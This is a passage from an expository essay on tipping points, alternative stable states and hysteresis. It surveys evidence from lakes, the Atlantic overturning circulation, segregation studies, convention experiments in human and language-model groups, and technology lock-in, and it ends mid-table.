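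In *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, Chen, Dong and colleagues write that controlled experiments are still the best evidence but take a long time. They offer a template for learning more from a single survey. Researchers decide in turn how to sample, which variables describe the state and which environmental factors to record. They then test statistically for alternative states, work out which factors are the drivers and infer the mechanism. Recording the environmental factors is the step that most helps to avoid the false positives described above, which arise from a driver or a difference that nobody measured.

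Hemraj and Carstensen (2025) question how far present methods capture real shifts between states unless researchers take a broad view of the ecosystem and its many feedbacks. *Detecting alternative attractors in ecosystem dynamics* offers a test that uses records over time, and finds that alternative behaviours are hard to tell apart when chance alone drives a population's fluctuations.

Evidence of a threshold in an underlying process is not enough to show that a system has alternative stable states. In *Multiple stable states and relationship between thresholds in processes and states*, Petraitis and Hoffman (2010) present a grazing model that has multiple stable states but no threshold in the underlying processes. Their model of two competing species shows thresholds and hysteresis-like behaviour even though it is linear.

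Because the evidence is so ambiguous, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Schröder and colleagues place it on whoever claims that a particular system has alternative stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter suggest reversing it. They argue that theory makes such states likely, and that wrongly assuming they are absent is dangerous because people will then expect pollution or overfishing to be easy to undo. But proving that a system has only one stable state would require showing that it reaches that state from every possible starting point, which is hardly ever practical. The two positions are compatible if the first is about what to believe and the second is about how careful to be. For example, a fisheries manager can leave a wide margin of safety without claiming that a second stable state has been demonstrated.

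### Five questions for a social system

The same criteria apply to a society, a market or a profession. They come down to five questions:

1. Which outside condition is the driver?
2. What are the two states, and how would an observer tell them apart?
3. Which reinforcing feedback has someone measured, and how strong is it?
4. What happened when the driver went back to its old value?
5. Did the observation last long enough to exclude a slow recovery?

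Suppose people in a city make 10 per cent of their trips by bus, and the city then makes its buses free for two years. By the end of that period the share has risen to 30 per cent, and the city brings back the old fare. The fare can reasonably be treated as an external driver if the council sets it without regard to how many people ride. The frequency of the buses is part of the system if the operator adds buses when the existing ones fill up.

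The feedback is plausible, since more passengers lead to more buses, which shorten waits and attract more passengers, but it also has to be strong enough to create a second stable state. For example, the free fare might at first attract 10 per cent more passengers, the operator might respond with 5 per cent more buses, and the shorter waits might bring in another 2 per cent. Each round would then be a fifth the size of the one before, and the total increase would level off at 12.5 per cent. Feedback this weak amplifies the effect of the free fare but cannot sustain the increase once the fare returns. A second stable state would require some level of bus use at which each round was larger than the last.

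If the share of trips by bus falls back to 10 per cent when the fare returns, that would count against hysteresis. If it stays near 30 per cent, the next step is to check whether other conditions also returned to what they were. Petrol may have become more expensive in the meantime, or the council may have signed a contract that keeps the extra buses running regardless of how many people use them.

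In a society, the equivalent of the turnover rule is to check how newcomers behave. Some passengers will keep taking the bus out of habit, or because they sold their cars. If people who move to the city after the fare returns to its old level also take the bus more than newcomers used to, something other than old habits is maintaining the new state. If they don't, the effect will probably fade as the original passengers move away.

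Researchers can rarely run the stricter tests on societies. No government would raise and lower unemployment benefits for decades to see where people's behaviour changes, and nobody can set up ten copies of a country and start them in different states. Researchers depend instead on natural experiments, in which events outside their control change conditions for some people but not others.

Introducing a tax or subsidy and later repealing it is close to a test for discontinuity. A similar region that never had the policy helps to show what else changed over the same period. However, a government's reasons for repealing a policy can distort the test. If it drops a subsidy because people had already stopped responding to it, the repeal will seem to have reversed a change that was already fading.

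Researchers can study a temporary shock instead of running the test for non-recovery. If a strike closes a railway line for three weeks, some commuters may never go back to it. The effect would outlast its cause, but it needn't involve a second stable state. The strike may just have forced them to find a route they would have preferred all along had they known about it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find out whether one commuter's choice depends on how many others make the same choice.

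Accidents of history can substitute for the test for divergence. A lottery may decide which towns get a new service first, or a border may separate villages that were otherwise alike. If the towns still differ long after all of them have the service on the same terms, their different starts are a likely reason. But neighbouring towns influence each other, which can erase a difference that would have lasted if they had been isolated.

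Researchers can run real experiments on small groups, including the test for random divergence. They can run dozens of copies of an online market under the same rules and see whether the copies settle on different customs. They can also introduce a discount in randomly chosen copies and then withdraw it. But these groups are artificial, as tanks of plankton are, and the ecologists' field results give reason not to assume that a whole society would behave the same way.

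## How often do ecosystems and the climate pass these tests?

Strict tests have confirmed alternative stable states in some laboratory cultures, and the evidence from small shallow lakes is reasonable, though disputed. The evidence is weaker for coastal waters, coral reefs and forests. Nobody can run such a test on an ocean current or an ice sheet, so claims about the climate rest mainly on models and on traces of past climates.

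### Yeast cultures and whole lakes

Baker's yeast suits these experiments because a dense culture grows faster than a sparse one. The cells break down table sugar outside themselves, and most of the product drifts off to their neighbours. In *Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse* (2012), Dai, Vorselen and colleagues moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium every day, with the degree of dilution as the driver. At moderate dilutions, cultures that started dense survived and cultures that started sparse died out, while above a critical dilution all of them died out. This was a divergence test with a known feedback and many replicate cultures. But because one of the two states is extinction, reducing the dilution afterwards cannot bring the yeast back unless someone adds cells.

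*Early warnings of regime shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar experiment on a whole lake in Michigan. Over three years, the researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake dominated by smaller fish, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The food web shifted, and the lake's fluctuations changed more than a year before the shift was complete. The comparison lake makes the weather an unlikely cause. However, the researchers manipulated only one lake, and the experiment could not reveal hysteresis because they added predators without later removing them. Lake Veluwe, where phosphorus rose and then fell, provides more direct evidence on hysteresis, although it was not a designed experiment.

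Scheffer, who did much to develop the theory for lakes, is a coauthor of *When can positive interactions cause alternative stable states in ecosystems?* (Kéfi, Holmgren and Scheffer, 2016). The paper concludes from the review of 35 experiments that ecosystems can have alternative stable states, but that this should not be treated as the rule.

### Searching more widely

Broader reviews have found less evidence. In *A scrutiny of the evidence for pressure-induced state shifts* (2014), Mac Nally, Albano and Fleishman searched for papers that used terms such as "regime shift" or "tipping point" in studying estuaries, lagoons and similar coastal waters. They found 376 and kept the 98 that claimed a stepped biological change, based the claim on data and met two further conditions.

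Many of these claims had little evidence behind them. Seventeen of the 98 papers relied on visual inspection of the data, without any statistical analysis. Thirteen used data collected only once, mostly by comparing places and treating the differences as changes over time. Twenty-six inferred alternative states, but only eight of the 98 papers offered any evidence of a feedback that could maintain a state, and 74 did not mention feedback.

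Mac Nally and colleagues judged that eight papers plausibly linked a sudden ecological change to a change in some pressure, but that none convincingly showed a tipping point. The usual reason was that the pressure had never eased. In the Hudson River estuary, for example, average phytoplankton levels fell from about 20 to 6 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre after zebra mussels arrived, but the mussels are still there, so nobody knows whether the old food web would return without them.

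In one lagoon in the Rhône delta, the pressure did ease. Floods cut the salinity from about 14 to 6 parts per thousand for three years. The seagrass persisted for two years and almost vanished in the third, then regained its former extent three to four years after the salinity rose again. Researchers who stopped surveying a year after the salinity recovered could easily have mistaken the near-absence of seagrass for a second stable state.

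The search terms favoured papers that claimed sudden change, so a sceptical choice of literature is unlikely to explain the result. A working group that included Mac Nally used the same search terms for freshwater systems and found reasonable evidence of alternative stable states only in small, shallow, permanent lakes.

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and added nutrients. Effects mostly grew larger and more variable as the pressure rose, without the jump at a certain strength that would be expected if thresholds were common. But simulations in the same paper showed that even modest variation between sites can hide real thresholds. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using thresholds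 as a general guide to management than against the existence of thresholds in particular places.

Even for shallow lakes, the claim that they have alternative stable states has been challenged. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues used data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a* (2023). They first simulated lakes with one and two stable states to check that their tests could tell the two kinds apart. The real lakes resembled the simulated ones with a single state. When they averaged the data over more than three years, algae increased steadily with nutrients.

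Defenders can answer that pooled data blur thresholds that differ from place to place, as they do in the lake model when the loss rate varies. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument more generally. The Amazon's stability depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and deforestation, so the critical value of any one condition depends on the others. This could make thresholds hard to find, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The argument is also weaker against Davidson and colleagues, who first tested their methods on simulated lakes.

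Ecologists have similar arguments about reefs and forests. According to Paige and colleagues, critics of the coral–algae model objected that reefs around the world had not been shown to tip as it predicts, and its defenders replied that such slow, often disturbed systems are hard to test. In the tropics, satellite data show that places with intermediate rainfall tend to have either dense forest or open savanna, with little in between. Fire may explain this pattern, because grass carries fires that kill young trees, while closed forest shades out the grass. Some ecologists attribute the pattern to differences between sites instead. But recent work suggests that studies underestimate the range of climates in which both states are possible if they ignore the effect of vegetation on climate.

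### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt also makes water denser, so if rain or meltwater dilutes the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the circulation slows. It then brings less salt from the south, which makes the northern water fresher still and creates a reinforcing feedback.

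The oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced this to a model with two boxes of water in 1961. With suitably chosen units it becomes

q = 1 − S

dS/dt = F − |q|S

Here q is the strength of the flow, the 1 is the push from the temperature difference between the boxes, S is the opposing effect of the salt difference, and F is the inflow of fresh water to the northern box. Flow in the normal direction can be steady only if F = q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. At F = 0.20 there is a strong stable flow of 0.72, an unstable one of 0.28, and a weak but stable backward flow of 0.17. If F rises above 0.25, the strong flow disappears, and the backward flow then persists until F falls to zero.

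The hysteresis survives in at least some models more detailed than the two-box one, which leaves out winds and eddies. *To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) analyses runs of the Community Earth System Model, a full climate model with about ten million variables, in which both a strong and a collapsed circulation are stable. The outcome depended on emissions and on a constant inflow of fresh water that the modellers imposed. With an inflow of 0.18 million cubic metres per second, the circulation recovered under an intermediate emissions scenario and collapsed under a high one. With 0.45 million, it collapsed under the intermediate scenario too.

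The outcome also depended on how fast carbon dioxide rose, as with the marble in the moving bowl. With the larger freshwater inflow, the circulation survived a rise of 0.5 parts per million a year but collapsed at 2.5 parts per million a year. No single level of warming therefore separates safety from collapse in this model.

Estimates of a warming threshold are therefore imprecise. van Westen (2026) gives a central estimate of 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C, and attributes the difficulty of estimating it partly to scarce evidence from past climates, few simulated collapses and biases in the models. Direct measurements don't help much yet, because continuous monitoring across the Atlantic began only in 2004.

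In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out that in at least one climate model, the circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others, although greenhouse gases follow exactly the same path. Better science could narrow the range for an unknown threshold but could not remove this randomness. They accept that the circulation may still have more than one stable state. In the ball-and-cup picture, random weather pushes the ball over a low ridge in some runs and not in others.

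Other evidence suggests that a complete collapse is hard to produce. Baker, Bell and colleagues, in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025), subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse warming or large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened in the models but did not stop in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and that water had to sink again somewhere. They concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely. It is still unclear whether the real ocean behaves like these models or like the one that collapses. Even without a second stable state, a severe weakening could do great damage.

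### What people claim about the rest of the climate

*The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest recent case that other parts of the Earth system have tipping points. According to the report, warming of 1.5 to 2 °C may trigger several of them (up to five, according to its discussion of governance), and many more become likely at the 2 to 3 °C expected under current policies.

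These estimates describe possible tipping and draw on a 2022 review. By Kopp and colleagues' reading of that review, the world may already have crossed five thresholds, the risk keeps growing with warming, and nothing physically special happens at 1.5 °C. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, add that a brief overshoot does not necessarily cause tipping and that slow systems such as ice sheets have more leeway than fast ones.

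The candidates also differ in kind. Ice sheet loss is self-reinforcing and irreversible on any timescale that matters to people, but it can take many centuries. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point researchers proposed, but Kopp and colleagues report that it shrinks in proportion to the forcing and that most scientists no longer consider it a tipping point.

### Early warning signals

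A system near a fold recovers slowly from small disturbances, which suggests a way to detect an approaching tipping point. Suppose a system returns to its stable state at rate k, so that a disturbance shrinks to exp(−kt) of its original size in time t. Random shocks add variance at rate s², and recovery removes it at 2k times the current variance, so the variance settles at s²/(2k). Measurements taken a time t apart have a correlation of exp(−kt).

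If k is 1 per month and s² is 2, the variance is 1 and the correlation from one month to the next is 0.37. If k halves to 0.5, the variance doubles to 2 and the correlation rises to 0.61. The fluctuations become about 41 per cent larger and last longer. An observer who knows nothing about the fold could in principle notice both changes.

The same thing happens in the lake model with a loss rate of 0.52. Raising the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07, just short of the fold at 0.074, cuts k from about 0.27 to 0.10. The variance nearly triples and the correlation over one time unit rises from 0.76 to 0.91, while the water stays fairly clear. The yeast cultures and the Michigan lake showed similar changes.

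A slower recovery does not always mean that a fold is near. With a loss rate of 0.70, the lake model has no fold and responds steeply but reversibly. Raising the inflow from 0.060 to 0.154 still cuts k from 0.50 to 0.05 and increases the variance tenfold, so both warning signs appear even though the lake has only one stable state. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, discuss other causes of slower recovery that involve no tipping point, and argue that researchers should test whether a tipping point exists before they take such signals to mean that it is approaching.

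Other false alarms occur without any change in recovery. Stormier weather raises s² and therefore the variance, but not the correlation. Better instruments can raise the measured correlation. If measurement error accounts for half the variance in an old record, a true correlation of 0.37 appears as 0.18, and replacing the instruments would seem to double it. Climate records that combine old ship logs with modern sensors are particularly prone to this problem.

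Short records cause missed warnings. To detect the halving of k in the monthly example, a researcher might compare the correlation in five years of data before the change with that in five years after it. A standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Conditions in many systems do not stay constant for ten years. A shock or a rapid change in conditions can also tip a system without any slowing down beforehand.

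Researchers can also overestimate how reliable a warning signal is by studying only systems that collapsed. Suppose that 5 lakes out of 100 are near a fold, and that a signal appears in 4 of those 5 but also in 19 of the other 95. A study of only the lakes that collapsed would report a success rate of 80 per cent, but only 4 of the 23 warnings, or about 17 per cent, would be correct.

Boettiger and Hastings identified a subtler version of this bias in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems that were not approaching a fold and kept only the runs that collapsed by chance. Common warning statistics gave too many false positives in these runs. Chance collapses tend to follow several pushes in the same direction, which look much like slow recovery just before the collapse. Experiments that follow every copy of a system, including those that survive,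 avoid the problem.

### Should climate scientists stop saying "tipping point"?

Kopp and colleagues think the phrase "tipping point" does more harm than good. They call a shutdown of the AMOC a matter of grave concern, but they object that one label now covers ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste, which have little in common, and that the word "point" suggests a precision the science lacks.

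Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the phrase "tipping point" gets people to act, although climate scientists adopted it in the 2000s partly for that purpose. In one experiment, one group received predictions of gradual climate change, another received predictions that included tipping points, and a third received no information. The first two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or whether action would help. This result suggests that the phrase adds little urgency, but it also doesn't show that the phrase makes people give up. Kopp and colleagues present their worry that it encourages fatalism as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

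Kopp and colleagues' best-supported concern is that people confuse policy targets with physical thresholds. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest this confusion was common among participants in international climate negotiations. Someone who believes that disaster begins at exactly 1.5 °C of warming might support risky emergency measures to stay just below that level, or stop believing scientists if warming passes it without visible catastrophe. Kopp and colleagues would rather describe separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, and call severe outcomes of unknown likelihood "potential surprises".

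Lenton, one of the scientists who brought the phrase into climate research, rejected the criticism in Grist, an environmental news outlet. He said that the paper misrepresented earlier work and that tipping points are real and well established. He and three colleagues also published a formal reply, *Advancing science, policy and action in tipping points research* (2025), in the same journal as the paper.

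Abrams and colleagues, who include Lenton, respond to the criticism that "tipping point" is vague by tightening the definition. They require self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, and would call a change that lacks any one of these an important transition, not a tipping point. The feedback must be strong enough that each unit of change produces at least one more, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker starts to squeal. The stricter definition is a real concession to the critics because it would exclude some looser uses of the term.

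Börner and Dijkstra share the concern about loose language and recall what happened to catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change. In the 1970s, enthusiasts applied it to subjects as varied as stock markets and linguistics, and it fell from favour when critics found many of these applications unjustified. Börner and Dijkstra propose defining tipping *events*, which researchers can check against data, instead of tipping points. The researcher fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour before the suspected event. If the model keeps failing afterwards, and a known feedback explains the failure, the system has tipped. The test separated collapses from recoveries in the simulated AMOC, but with the larger freshwater inflow it did so only when the linear model allowed for swings lasting centuries. A version limited to swings over decades misclassified some runs.

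These definitions classify some real cases differently. Börner and Dijkstra allow tipping to be reversible, so a lake with a steep response and only one stable state could qualify. Abrams and colleagues would exclude it unless the change was hard to reverse. Mac Nally and colleagues reserve the term for changes that last even after the pressure eases and people try to restore the system. Lake Veluwe would not qualify under their definition, because its plants came back. This strict definition partly explains why they found no convincing tipping points in coastal waters, but they also found few sudden changes of any kind that they could tie to a cause.

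## Do social norms and neighbourhoods tip?

Conventions can tip in laboratory groups, where a determined minority that reaches a certain size can overturn an established practice. Census data also suggest a threshold in how white Americans respond to minority neighbours, but economists disagree about how much segregation this threshold explains. Most of this research measured rapid change but did not then remove the pressure to see whether the change reversed, so it is much weaker evidence of hysteresis than of tipping.

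### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The political scientist Morton Grodzins wrote in 1957 of a "tip point", the share of black residents past which the white residents of an American neighbourhood would leave. *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly, 2009) reports that writers of the time described this process as universal and rarely reversed. Their accounts inspired the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in 1971 that a neighbourhood could lose all its white residents even if most of them were willing to live in a mixed one.

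In Schelling's model, each white household has a minimum share of white neighbours that it will accept, and it leaves if the share falls below that. Easterly sets out a simple version in which white buyers have first refusal on every home. If F(w) is the proportion of white households that would accept a neighbourhood with a white share of w, the neighbourhood is at equilibrium when

w = F(w)

Suppose the minimum white share that white households will accept follows a bell curve with an average of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The equilibria are then at 0, 86 and 99.2 per cent white, and the middle one is unstable. If the white share starts at 84 per cent, only about 82 per cent of white households will accept it. When the share falls to 82 per cent, about 75 per cent will accept it, then 48 per cent, then almost none. If the share starts at 88 per cent, it climbs to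 99.2 per cent. A neighbourhood that is one quarter non-white therefore does not last, even though the typical white household would accept it.

This chain reaction happens because the households are so similar. Easterly also considers three equal groups with minimum white shares of 30, 60 and 90 per cent. If the strictest group leaves, the white share settles at two thirds, which is still enough for the other two groups. This neighbourhood has four stable states, and the change from one to the next is fairly modest.

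### How strong does social influence have to be?

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before joining, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, because everyone else would need at least two others to be rioting first.

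The two crowds are almost identical, so a crowd's behaviour can be an unreliable indicator of what its members want. The example doesn't demonstrate hysteresis, because it compares two different crowds.

William Brock, one of the economists behind the lake model, and Steven Durlauf published a model in 2001 that does produce hysteresis:

m = tanh(B(h + Jm))

Suppose the employees of a firm choose each day whether to wear a tie. Their average choice, m, is +1 if everyone wears one and −1 if nobody does. The private incentive to wear a tie is h, the pull of other people's choices is J, and B is how much these payoffs matter relative to chance, which covers all the personal reasons the model leaves out. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. The average appears on both sides of the equation because each employee's choice both depends on it and contributes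 to it.

Two stable states can exist only if BJ is greater than 1. Below 1, each round of imitation is smaller than the one before, as with the extra buses in the earlier example, but social influence can still greatly amplify a change. With BJ = 0.8, raising Bh from −0.2 to 0.2 increases the share of tie-wearers from 21 to 79 per cent. If nobody cared what others wore, the share would rise only from 40 to 60 per cent. Lowering Bh to −0.2 again reverses the whole increase.

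With BJ = 1.5 and no private incentive either way, the firm can settle at 93 per cent tie-wearers or at 7 per cent. Suppose it starts at 93 per cent and the office gets warmer, which makes ties uncomfortable. Tie-wearing declines gradually to 79 per cent as Bh falls to about −0.21 (the fold), then collapses to 4 per cent. Repairing the air conditioning brings Bh back to zero, but tie-wearing recovers only to 7 per cent. The custom returns only if the firm makes ties privately attractive enough to raise Bh above about 0.21.

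J is hard to measure in a real group. Colleagues may dress alike because they copy each other, because the firm hires similar people or because they all sit in the same warm office.

### Thresholds in the American census

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping between 1970 and 2000 in the census tracts, districts of about 4,000 people, of more than 100 metropolitan areas. In each metropolitan area they used two thirds of the tracts to locate the most likely tipping point, and the remaining third to measure how much white population growth changed at that point. They split the tracts because a search for the largest break in noisy data will find one, and measuring it in the same data would exaggerate its size.

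White population growth dropped sharply once a census tract's minority share passed a tipping point, usually between 5 and 20 per cent. Ten-year growth, as a share of the tract's original population, was lower just past the tipping point than just before it, by about 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant views, as expected if their preferences were part of the cause.

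But the minority population grew only slightly faster just past the threshold than just below it. Total population growth and new construction both fell. So the drop seems to come partly from white households that never moved into new homes, as well as from white residents who left.

Card and colleagues explain the drop with a model that has a fold. As minority demand for homes rises, a mixed neighbourhood stays stable while its minority share gradually increases, until the mixed equilibrium disappears and the remaining white households leave. If demand then falls back to its earlier level, the neighbourhood will typically keep changing, because it has already passed the unstable point between the mixed and all-minority states. The model therefore predicts hysteresis, but the evidence does not establish it in real neighbourhoods. Minority shares were rising in most American cities during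 these decades, so comparing tracts on either side of a threshold cannot show what would happen if demand fell.

Easterly used the same census database and came to a more sceptical conclusion. Drastic change was common, with white residents' share of the population falling by at least 50 percentage points in nearly 10 per cent of the tracts he studied. But when he fitted a smooth curve relating each tract's change in white share to its white share in 1970, the largest falls were in the whitest neighbourhoods, which Schelling's model predicts should be stable or become whiter. When he let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. He thinks most of the change is more likely to have happened because white residents moved to outer suburbs.

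He also objects that Card and colleagues tested only for instability near a threshold. Schelling's account requires that instability, but it also makes predictions about neighbourhoods far from the threshold, and those failed. But his own method fits a smooth curve with the same shape everywhere, which may blur jumps that occur at 5 per cent in one city and 20 per cent in another.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Card and the same co-authors later reported that tipping appears to be one-sided, and that neighbourhoods below the threshold attract both white and minority residents. If so, mostly white neighbourhoods need not become whiter, which answers one of Easterly's objections. His finding that the whitest neighbourhoods changed most, which also held in separate decades, is harder to explain. The evidence for a local threshold is good, but it doesn't establish that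 tipping explains American segregation as a whole. Segregation also declined over the period. Spreading both groups evenly would have required 75 per cent of either white or non-white residents to move in 1970, and 53 per cent in 2000.

### Changing a convention in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the size of a minority while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do in a city. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name, although its members didn't know the group's size and saw only their partners' choices.

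The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent were. In one pair of groups, the new name spread only in the group that had one more confederate.

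Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent figure to be universal. In their model, the critical size rises with the number of past rounds that people take into account. They also note that emotional attachment to a real custom could add resistance, whereas participants in the experiment had no reason to care what a stranger's face was called.

Testing for hysteresis would have required removing the confederates after they succeeded, and the article describes no such trial. The new name would probably have survived in a group where everyone had adopted it, since anyone who went back to the old name would have lost money. The outcome is less clear for a group where 72 per cent had adopted it.

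Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, changed people's preferences instead of adding confederates. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 societies, most with 20 members, who were paired at random and chose between blue and green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over time, a growing number of members earned more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the society had switched. When partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the society who chose the opposite colour to theirs, so the first people to switch paid the most.

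In their model, the share of people who must abandon the old norm before others have an incentive to follow is

f = 0.5 − 0.5b/p

where b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty, the threshold is 30 per cent of the society. If it is 14 per cent of the penalty, the threshold is 43 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would switch when the threshold was below about 35 per cent and would otherwise remain in a "conformity trap". The model correctly predicted the outcome in 96 per cent of societies. When participants set the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and the harmful norm persisted.

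This comes closer to demonstrating alternative stable states. Some societies stayed with blue after everyone preferred green, and a society that had already settled on green would have had no reason to leave it. However, preferences moved only from blue to green, so the experiment traced only half of the hysteresis loop. A related column by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, uses "hysteresis" for norms that may no longer reflect people's attitudes. That use is looser, since slow adjustment can also make a norm lag behind attitudes.

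### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar naming game with AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They used four language models released in 2023 and 2024, and every agent in a population ran on the same model. In the main version, agents were paired from a population of 24, and each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

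Every population settled on a single letter, but identical populations with no history did not always settle on the same one, which resembles the ecologists' test for random divergence. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a two-letter game with one of the models, agents chose M 51 per cent of the time in their first round and 56 per cent by their third. The bias arose from how agents responded to different histories of matches and mismatches, so testing an agent alone would not have revealed it.

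Ashery and colleagues then introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to a 67 per cent majority, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. One model's populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents, so using that letter wasn't a stable state for that model.

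These trials covered switches in both directions but did not remove the committed agents after a switch. The result of removing them would probably depend on which letter the population had switched to. It should keep a letter it favours, but drift back from one it abandons by itself.

Critics argued that the agents might be reproducing patterns from their training data, and that the rules of the game made some of the results trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the rules are standard in this field and that the critics overlook the collective bias and the critical-mass effects. Ashery and colleagues had also found biased agreement when they replaced the letters with random strings, so memorised letters are an unlikely explanation, though the agents may still have memorised a way of playing. The objection matters most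 when generalising beyond the game. The reply also claims that the critical-mass results match those from human experiments, but the match is loose because the agents' results range from 2 to 67 per cent.

### Do researchers see social tipping everywhere?

In *Social Tipping Points Everywhere?* (2023), the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit warned that researchers were overusing the idea. If any fast or welcome social change counts as tipping, the term no longer identifies a distinct kind of change. She did not reject the whole field, and later worked with Lenton on the Global Tipping Points Report.

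The histories of handshaking and smoking in public places are not enough to show that either norm tipped. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* lists both as examples of norm change. Shaking hands suddenly became inappropriate at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but an outside danger could have caused this without any imitation, and handshakes have since returned in many places. Smoking in public places became less acceptable while laws and medical knowledge also changed.

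Many people who study deliberate "positive" tipping accept that they need to show a mechanism. *Operationalising positive tipping points towards global sustainability* (Lenton et al., 2022) sets out ways to look for reinforcing feedbacks, such as some technologies becoming cheaper as more people use them, and for the conditions that would let a small intervention spread.

Supporters can also argue that waiting for proof has drawbacks. A subsidy for heat pumps may be worth paying even if their use never becomes self-sustaining. This is a good reason to try the policy, but it doesn't settle when a government should stop paying. If there is a second stable state, the government can end the subsidy once enough homes have switched; otherwise, ending it will undo some of the gain.

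### When people can see the change coming

People, unlike lakes, can respond to forecasts of their own behaviour, so a change in shared expectations can be enough to tip a social norm. Suppose 93 per cent of the employees in the tie example wear ties, with BJ = 1.5 and no private incentive either way. If they all come to expect that only 40 per cent will wear one tomorrow, about 35 per cent will, even though neither the temperature nor anyone's taste in clothes has changed. If they then expect 35 per cent, about 29 per cent will, and the share keeps falling towards 7 per cent. If they had instead expected 60 per cent at the start, the share would have climbed back towards 93 per cent.

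A forecast that only one person believes has little effect, and moving first can be costly even when everybody wants change. Andreoni and colleagues include this in their model by giving each person a separate threshold:

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

Here γ is the number of rounds by which people expect their own switch to bring the change forward. When the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty, someone who expects to speed up the change by at least 1.5 rounds will switch before anyone else has. When the benefit is 14 per cent of the penalty, they must expect to speed it up by more than six rounds. People who think the change will come just as soon without their help have a reason to wait, so their confidence that a norm will end can help keep it in place.

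Opponents who foresee a change can also block it by raising the penalty for nonconformity. In the model, increasing the penalty from 2.5 to about 7 times the benefit raises the tipping threshold from 30 to 43 per cent, which is enough to prevent the switch. For example, older club members who want to keep a dress code could refuse entry to anyone without a tie.

Expectations also make the evidence from housing harder to interpret. Card and colleagues found no sharp change in rents or house prices at the tipping point. This fits their model, which leaves out expectations and in which rents change smoothly because minority buyers replace white ones. But it could also mean that buyers had already anticipated the change. Card and colleagues note that house prices depend on the rents buyers expect in future, so if buyers foresee that a neighbourhood will tip, prices may change years before the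 mix of residents does.

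## When does a technology become hard to abandon?

A technology can be hard to abandon because many other people use it, or because its users have paid costs they can't recover. The number of other users matters only if people's choices affect each other, as with the tie-wearers. Unrecoverable costs can keep a single firm using a technology whatever other firms do.

### When each buyer influences the next

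The economist Brian Arthur modelled how other users influence a buyer's choice in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that became *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from its use, an effect economists call increasing returns. Buyers arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and keep whatever they choose.

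Suppose the farmers in a district are replacing their horses with one of two makes of tractor. Each sale raises that make's value to later buyers by 2, because mechanics get more practice with it and shops stock more of its parts.

| Buyer | Value of make A | Value of make B |
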